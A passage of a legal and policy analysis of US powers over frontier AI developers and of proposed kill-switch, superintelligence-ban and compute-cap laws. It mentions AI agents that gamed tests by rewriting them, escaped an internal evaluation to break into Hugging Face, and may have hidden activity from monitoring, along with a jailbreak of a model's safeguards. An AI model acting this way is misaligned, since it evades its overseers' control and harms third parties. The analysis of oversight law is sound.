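| Allocation order (same Act) | A defence need, normally during a shortage | The company supplies, diverts or stops using materials, services or facilities | Possibly, but this is largely untested |
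| Plant seizure (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company fails to fill a compulsory military order | The company hands over its plant, for rent | Only if a model counts as an "article" |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Everyone stops dealing in property with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign link |
| Export controls | A controlled item is going to a foreign country or person | The company stops the transfer unless it has a licence | No, but they can restrict who uses the models |
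| Supply-chain exclusion | Someone could sabotage or manipulate a product the government uses | Agencies and their contractors remove the product from government systems | No |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the Act's routine power, the priority order, from broader powers that presidents have rarely used. A company must fill a priority order before its other work. Defence agencies regularly use these orders to buy goods and services, including software.

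A priority order could take compute away from a developer. Suppose that a provider rents 100,000 chips to one developer and the Pentagon orders the use of 80,000 of them for a year. The provider would have to put the Pentagon first, and the Act would protect it if the developer sued for breach of contract. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the Pentagon would pay:

80,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.4 billion

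The Pentagon would also need a defence use for the chips. It would struggle to justify renting them and leaving them idle just to stop a reckless developer from training on them. And the developer could look for another provider.

The Defense Production Act's broader powers let the president make a company accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop making something or using a facility. That could include an order to stop training a model. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that stopping AI agents that attack other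 companies' servers counts as national defence.

However, the same regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would not meet defence needs, or would badly disrupt the normal economy. Allocation is meant to deal with shortages, which a dangerous model does not create. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague laws, an approach known as the major questions doctrine.

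The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but the administration has kept using it. On 8 October Trump announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, which covers financial support, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). He invoked the Act again on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Title III had the same expiry date as the compulsory powers, so Congress has probably renewed both, though a developer that received an order would want to see the renewal law.

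In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have repeatedly broadened the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. This history might help a president who wanted to treat AI safety as a defence matter. But companies seldom sue over subsidies, so courts have had few chances to decide how broad the definition can be.

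### Taking over a plant

The Defense Production Act also allowed the president to requisition equipment, materials and facilities until 1953, when Congress let the power lapse. He had to find that the defence need was immediate and that no other source could meet it. He also had to try other ways of getting the property on fair terms, and pay the owner. This was the closest the Act came to allowing the government to confiscate compute.

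A narrower power is still in force under 50 U.S.C. 3816, which Congress passed in 1948 as part of a military draft law. It lets the president place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses, misses the deadline or delivers the wrong quality, the president can immediately take possession of its plant and run it to produce what the government needs. The government must pay fair rent. A company officer who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to three years. Another statute gives the president a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent.

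The 1948 law covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, so renting out chips or answering users' questions probably falls outside it. The government might argue that a set of trained weights is an article and that a data centre is the plant that makes it. Even if that argument succeeded, the president could seize only a facility belonging to the company that failed to fill the order, and most developers don't own their data centres.

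Congress authorised seizure only for production, so even if the government won both arguments, it could not take a data centre to switch it off. The law is better suited to use against a developer that refuses to supply the military with a model than against one that trains models recklessly.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Blocking freezes the property without changing who owns it. The Act permits confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreign parties who took part.

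The government can sometimes freeze the property of American organisations. In Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets, reasoning that foreigners could benefit from property that an American corporation legally owned. A president might make a similar argument about OpenAI, because the Japanese company SoftBank is one of its largest investors. But owning shares in a company does not normally give an investor a legal interest in its equipment.

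The need for a foreign threat is a bigger obstacle. If managers in San Francisco run a hacking test without isolating it properly, the danger is domestic. The president would have a better argument if a developer protected its weights so poorly that foreign spies could steal them. But he would then be punishing the potential victim of the theft, and a court might ask why he did not act against the spies.

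In January 2021 Trump used the Act to order the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreigners who rent their machines. Five years later the Supreme Court struck down the core of his emergency tariffs, which were also based on the Act. A president who used it to shut an American company's data centre could expect judges to be similarly sceptical.

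### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a sensitive item abroad. The department's rules cover information as well as goods. The "deemed export" rule treats a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as having exported it to that person's home country, unless the person is a US permanent resident.

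The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a criminal fine, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Companies also have fewer ways to challenge these decisions in court. The 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers.

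The department can control only what crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, so it cannot use these powers to take a cluster in Texas or stop an American company from buying more chips for it. Such controls are still a serious restriction for a developer with users in many countries and researchers from many more.

### Youngstown and the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a weapons shortage, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, and the mills went back to their owners.

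Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizure, the 1948 plant-seizure law and the requisition power, which was then still in force. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. Its lawyers described one procedure under the requisition power as too slow for the crisis. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes and decided against it in 1947. Black did not accept that commanding the armed forces entitled Truman to take over factories at home.

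Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He sorted presidential actions into three groups:

1. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power, because he can use his own powers and those Congress has given him.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
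3. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and can succeed only if the Constitution gives him power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had already set out when a president could seize property.

A priority order for computing services would belong in the first group if the Pentagon needed them. An order to pause an unsafe training run might fall into the second, because Congress has not said whether the president can stop one. Seizing a developer's data centre because its leaders were reckless would probably fall into the third, because Congress has kept a plant-seizure law with strict conditions and let the requisition power lapse the year after Youngstown. The government could reply that Congress did not forbid requisition by letting the power lapse. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Supreme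 Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. But Congress has no comparable history of tolerating the seizure of American companies for bad management.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.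 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act would imply that it was essential to the military.

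The strength of the Defense Production Act threat depended on what Hegseth wanted. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, wrote that if Hegseth wanted the same Claude on different contract terms, the president's power to allocate services on any conditions he considers necessary would help the government. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment by forcing Anthropic to express values it rejects.

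Hegseth chose the label. Amodei publicly refused his terms on 26 February, and the next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth declared on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, that order would have forced Amazon and Google, which rent machines to Anthropic and sell cloud services to the Pentagon, to choose between the two customers. Hegseth could therefore have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power without seizing any hardware. Government lawyers later interpreted the order much more narrowly. They said in court that the restrictions would not stop military contractors from using Claude in their other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

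### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. It argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond. It also argued that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statutes and had no reasonable basis for his decision. In California it also argued, based on Youngstown, that Trump had no authority to issue his order to the agencies.

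Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in California on 26 March. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the label under the other statute, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

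On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that Hegseth and Trump had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and should have heard from the company before acting. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The Pentagon had first suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the day after the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei saying they were "very close" to a deal. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic.

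Anthropic lost its Youngstown claim, however. Lin said the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional power to tell his own agencies what software to use. A company whose data centre the president had seized would have a stronger claim, because taking private property is very different from managing federal agencies.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, partly because it was applying a statute with different wording. The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which was before the D.C. Circuit, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation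 does not require a bad motive. He said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He agreed that Anthropic had noble intentions, but noted that it shaped each new version of Claude through training and that the military would need new versions.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the decision lets the government treat open and honest licence terms as a security threat. Henderson has the better reading of the list of verbs, since "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both describe hostile acts. In Katsas's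 favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though the older law was limited to adversaries.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the Constitution, and different wording does not explain why. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the majority said it had acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term. Lin found no urgency that could justify acting before hearing from Anthropic, but the majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

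On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the label under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the label under the other statute, the contractor boycott and most of the agencies' bans.

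### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. By the company's account, the department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

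The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thought it had probably sent an "is informed" letter under the export rules, and he considered three things the department might have been trying to control.

Model weights fit the rules best, because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers it needed to fix whatever worried the government.

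The government could also try to control dangerous answers. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a cyberweapon, that answer might count as controlled technology. This theory supports blocking such answers, but it supports banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop them.

A ban on all foreign use of a model, regardless of its output, has the weakest legal basis. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

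The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. News reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

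Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. But the government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That is hard to explain if the abilities were the problem, although it would make sense if only Anthropic had refused to act. Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, which made it easier for Anthropic's supporters to see the letter as part of the Pentagon dispute.

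The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had worked with the government on its safeguards and added a new classifier, a program that blocks attempts to exploit the model. It then restored access gradually (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The fix suggests that the safeguards could be improved, but it does not show how dangerous the original fault was. No judge ruled on the letter, so its legal theory remains untested.

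Anthropic kept all its compute during those 18 days and could use it for other models. The letter worked much like a shutdown order, except that its stated purpose was to deny foreigners access. An American developer with a dangerous model and a reliable way to check nationality could have kept serving every American customer.

### What the powers were built for

Congress designed these laws to get weapons made, keep technology from rival countries and protect military systems from sabotage. Apart from emergency control of electricity, which affects a data centre's supply, they offer few ways to stop a domestic developer from using its machines. An allocation order comes closest, but a court would have to accept a new use for a power meant to deal with shortages.

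None of these powers depends on whether a developer's leaders were reckless. In the June dispute, Sacks said that Anthropic knew of a serious flaw and kept selling the model anyway, which would be something like recklessness. If there was no substantial risk, as Anthropic said, that charge would fail. But the Commerce Department did not have to prove either version before sending its letter. Under these laws, a leader's state of mind matters mainly after the government has given an order, because deliberately disobeying it can be a crime.

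This makes the powers easier to use against a reckless developer, but also against a careful one. The D.C. Circuit upheld a security label against a company whose intentions it did not question. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside evaluators find its risks unacceptable, as long as the law protects companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

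## Thresholds for action in laws written for AI

Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would let officials stop a dangerous AI model without relying on powers meant for war or export control. The European Union, California and New York have passed narrower laws.

Each law sets three thresholds. The first determines which companies and models the law covers, usually by compute, cost or revenue. The second is the trigger, the fact that officials must establish before they can act. The third limits how severe their response may be. For example, a road-safety law might cover lorries over 3.5 tonnes, let an inspector act when the brakes fail a test, and allow a fine for worn brakes but a ban from the road only if the brakes don't work at all.

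### Which developers the laws cover

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The Act covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company operating the system must also offer it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

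Other laws count the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and with an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, the Kill Switch Act's cost test converts as follows:

$100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours

50 million × 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

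The bill's threshold falls between the European and Californian ones. Repeating GPT-4's training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost roughly $37 million, so it would exceed the EU's threshold but not the other two.

The models a cost test covers also change with the price of computing. If better chips halved the cost of an operation, $100 million would buy about 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would exempt some models that it covers now.

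On a strict reading of the bill's revenue test, a model released in March 2027 would not make its operator qualify until 2028, because it earned nothing in 2026. By then a newer model may have replaced it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all of a company's revenue. But a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing would not meet the revenue test in either the bill or SB 53, however dangerous its research.

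### What triggers the Kill Switch Act

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, if they happen outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
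- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The minimum harm requirement applies only to unintended conduct, not to loss of control. Taken literally, the term "loss of control" could cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. Developers often see behaviour like this, so DHS would usually have an incident to cite.

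The limit on how severe the action can be matters more in such cases. DHS must choose an action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could order the developer to stop running the model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down completely. Suspending one customer's account might be proportionate if an agent kept trying to break into a hospital on the customer's behalf. Closing a service with a billion users because an agent cheated on a programming task would be much harder to justify.

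None of the listed actions clearly stops a developer from training another model on the same machines. The bill mentions compute directly only in the part about rules, where DHS must consider requiring developers to be able to throttle a system's "compute allocation". A model throttled to a tenth of its usual chips, for example, could still serve hospitals while other customers waited. Lieu's office describes throttling as something developers would have to be able to do, but the bill lets DHS decide whether to require it. The department could argue that it may order throttling anyway, since under the bill an order "may include" the listed actions.

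A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and usage data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS then checks compliance by audit, remote data or inspection. Preserving the weights helps investigators but leaves the developer with a model it could switch back on.

The developer has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to decide. The order stays in force throughout, which can take up to a week. If DHS doesn't answer in time, the request counts as denied. The developer also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill does not require it to wait for DHS first, so a developer losing millions of dollars a day would probably go to court at once.

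### How fault affects the fine

A company that broke the Act could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. DHS would have to give it notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a fine, though not before ordering a shutdown.

DHS must weigh several factors when it sets the fine, including the company's "degree of culpability", earlier violations, good-faith efforts to comply, and whether the company reported the problem itself. Suppose two developers fail to shut down a model for a week. The one whose chief executive told staff to ignore DHS until the end of the financial quarter should pay far more than the one whose off switch broke and whose engineers worked through the night to repair it.

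Both would still have received the same order, because the order depends on what the system did. DHS would not have to show that anyone had been careless, let alone reckless. The nearest exception is sabotage of a shutdown instruction. The bill does not specify who has to commit the sabotage, so an executive who blocked a shutdown might count. Even then, DHS would have to show only the interference, not what the executive knew about the danger.

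Tying an emergency power to an incident is sensible, since officials can see that a model is attacking servers long before they can find out who ignored a warning. But the Act would do little about leaders whose recklessness had not yet caused an incident, because DHS could not act on evidence of ignored warnings alone.

### Whether the Act would have covered the July attack

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, and the bill fits neither case well.

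The biggest obstacle is the bill's exclusion of structured testing. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside that test. DHS could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in "a controlled environment", which did not include Hugging Face's servers. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", a phrase that the bill does not define and that OpenAI would rely on.

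OpenAI could also object that it had not released one of the models involved. The Act covers companies that offer their technology to third parties. It could be read to apply only to the systems they offer, or to any expensive system operated by a company that qualifies because of one product. The narrower reading is more natural because the bill requires the company to offer "such technology" and earn its revenue from it. Roll Call reported that the attacker combined an existing GPT model with the unreleased one, so under the narrower reading DHS might be able to order OpenAI to restrict the released model but not the other.

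DHS might have a better argument about earlier events. Since May, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training, which is not obviously a test. If DHS could show that the agents were hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitoring, the concealment trigger might apply even without any damage. DHS would still have to meet the third-party requirement.

An order would also have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had cut them off, and it would then have had 15 days to report the incident to DHS. An order at that point could have prevented a repeat, but only if it covered tests as well as products.

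The June dispute fits even less well, because officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and a weakness nobody has exploited is not an incident. Congress could cover both cases with two amendments. One would limit the testing exclusion to effects that stay inside the test, and the other would allow orders where there is strong evidence of imminent danger. The second would give DHS considerably more discretion.

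That discretion already worries the bill's opponents. The headline complaint in Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) is that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, replies that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that customers will trust AI more if it has brakes.

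Critics exaggerate when they say DHS could act "on a whim", since it would need an incident, would have to report to Congress and could lose in court. But they are right that the trigger for loss of control is broad, and that an automatic refusal after five days without a response gives a developer little protection within the department. A narrower definition of loss of control would weaken the objection while still letting DHS act in a real emergency.

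The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### What a 30-day fine would cost

A developer that defied an emergency order for 30 days could owe:

30 × $20 million = $600 million

The maximum penalty over the same period for violating the Act's ordinary requirements, such as keeping a working off switch, would be $60 million. In practice, a company could pay nothing, because the bill forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

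At an assumed $25,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $2.5 billion, excluding the building, cables and cooling. The maximum 30-day fine for defiance is 24% of that. It would cover less than six days of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which cost $3.1 billion a month.

A developer that earned more than $20 million a day from a model, or $7.3 billion a year, would lose less money by defying the order and paying the fine than by switching the model off, before counting the cost of running it. The bill partly addresses this by letting DHS refer a case to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court to step in. If the developer also defied the court, it could be held in contempt and its executives could face jail.

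### Bans, pauses and dissolution

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply before any incident occurred. It would permanently outlaw systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' earlier one-page summary set a lower threshold by including systems that only matched people across a broad range of tasks.

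The Casar-Sanders bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

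The trigger that could matter soonest is a ban on "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to deceive people, help design biological weapons or modify the system's own functions. The ban would prohibit developers from building, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

The penalties in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* are far heavier than those in the Kill Switch Act. According to MeriTalk, the "corporate death penalty" would cancel a company's charter and permanently end its business, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Under the act, a new agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown.

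Destroying a system presumably means deleting its weights, including the backups. The chips would still work, and their owner could rent them to somebody else. Sanders has separately proposed a measure that would affect hardware directly. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That would deny future capacity to careful developers as well as reckless ones, and would not affect existing data centres.

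Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the superintelligence bill would outlaw models already in use. One banned trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with research.

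Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Sanders says it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products while their leaders admit to losing control. These arguments support regulation but don't address Schlangen's point about existing models. If Sanders and Casar mean to ban those models, the bill needs a transition period, because otherwise a developer would break the law by possessing its own product the day the ban took effect. If they don't mean to ban them, the bill needs a measurable test for each trait.

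Some people in the industry also object to a pause in America without an agreement with China. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. The proposal is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although employees at several leading AI companies have endorsed it.

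### Testing before release

A year earlier, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more limited bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under it, the Energy Department would run a testing programme for models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, or at least $30 million for 30 days. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty, by contrast, is a maximum.

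The trigger is a refusal to cooperate. A developer must take part in the programme and hand over information when asked, but the bill sets no score that a model has to reach. A developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the model. Congress would have to decide what to do about that after the Energy Department had proposed a permanent system of oversight.

The proposals could eventually affect compute because they would have to include ways to monitor hardware and cloud services continuously, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill also lists nationalisation among the options the programme would consider if superintelligence seems likely. It would let officials study taking over a developer, but they would need another law to carry out a takeover. The Senate has not debated the bill on the floor.

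### Slowing every large developer

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

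A power to block training runs would fill the largest gap in the Kill Switch Act, which applies to systems after something has gone wrong. But officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Companies and evaluators often disagree even about models they have already tested, so the law would need to specify how much evidence is enough to block a run.

David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). That suspicion is reasonable whenever an industry leader requests regulation, but the waiting period is poor evidence for it because it would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. Expensive audits are a more plausible way to exclude small rivals, and Congress could limit that effect by exempting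 developers below a high spending threshold.

SB 27, a California bill introduced by Senator Josh Becker on 8 December, contains a similar waiting period. It would also limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

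The bill leaves the percentage blank. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If all of that had counted as frontier research, a 25% cap would have required the company to move a quarter of its fleet, or about 425,000 H100 equivalents, to other work, such as answering users' questions. Companies would keep all their machines, and the state would not have to prove fault.

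Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but worry that developers could avoid it by doing their research with models trained on fewer than 10²⁵ operations. They also note that independent checks on compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Removing the exemption for smaller models would fix the first problem. The delay is more serious for a law about compute, because until the checks begin, the state would depend largely on each developer's own account of how it used its chips.

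### Laws already in force

The European Commission has the strongest power of the three governments that have enacted AI laws. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it from the European market. If the provider refuses, the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

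For a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, the same as the penalty for 30 days of defiance under the Kill Switch Act. Because the fine would rise with revenue, a large company would find it harder to treat as a routine expense. But a recall ends the model's use only in Europe, so the developer could keep running it in Texas for American customers. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so, like the Kill Switch Act, it would be hard to apply to the July attack.

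California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let state officials order a shutdown, which helps explain why Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws about nuisance and unfair competition.

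New York's RAISE Act has similar coverage but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

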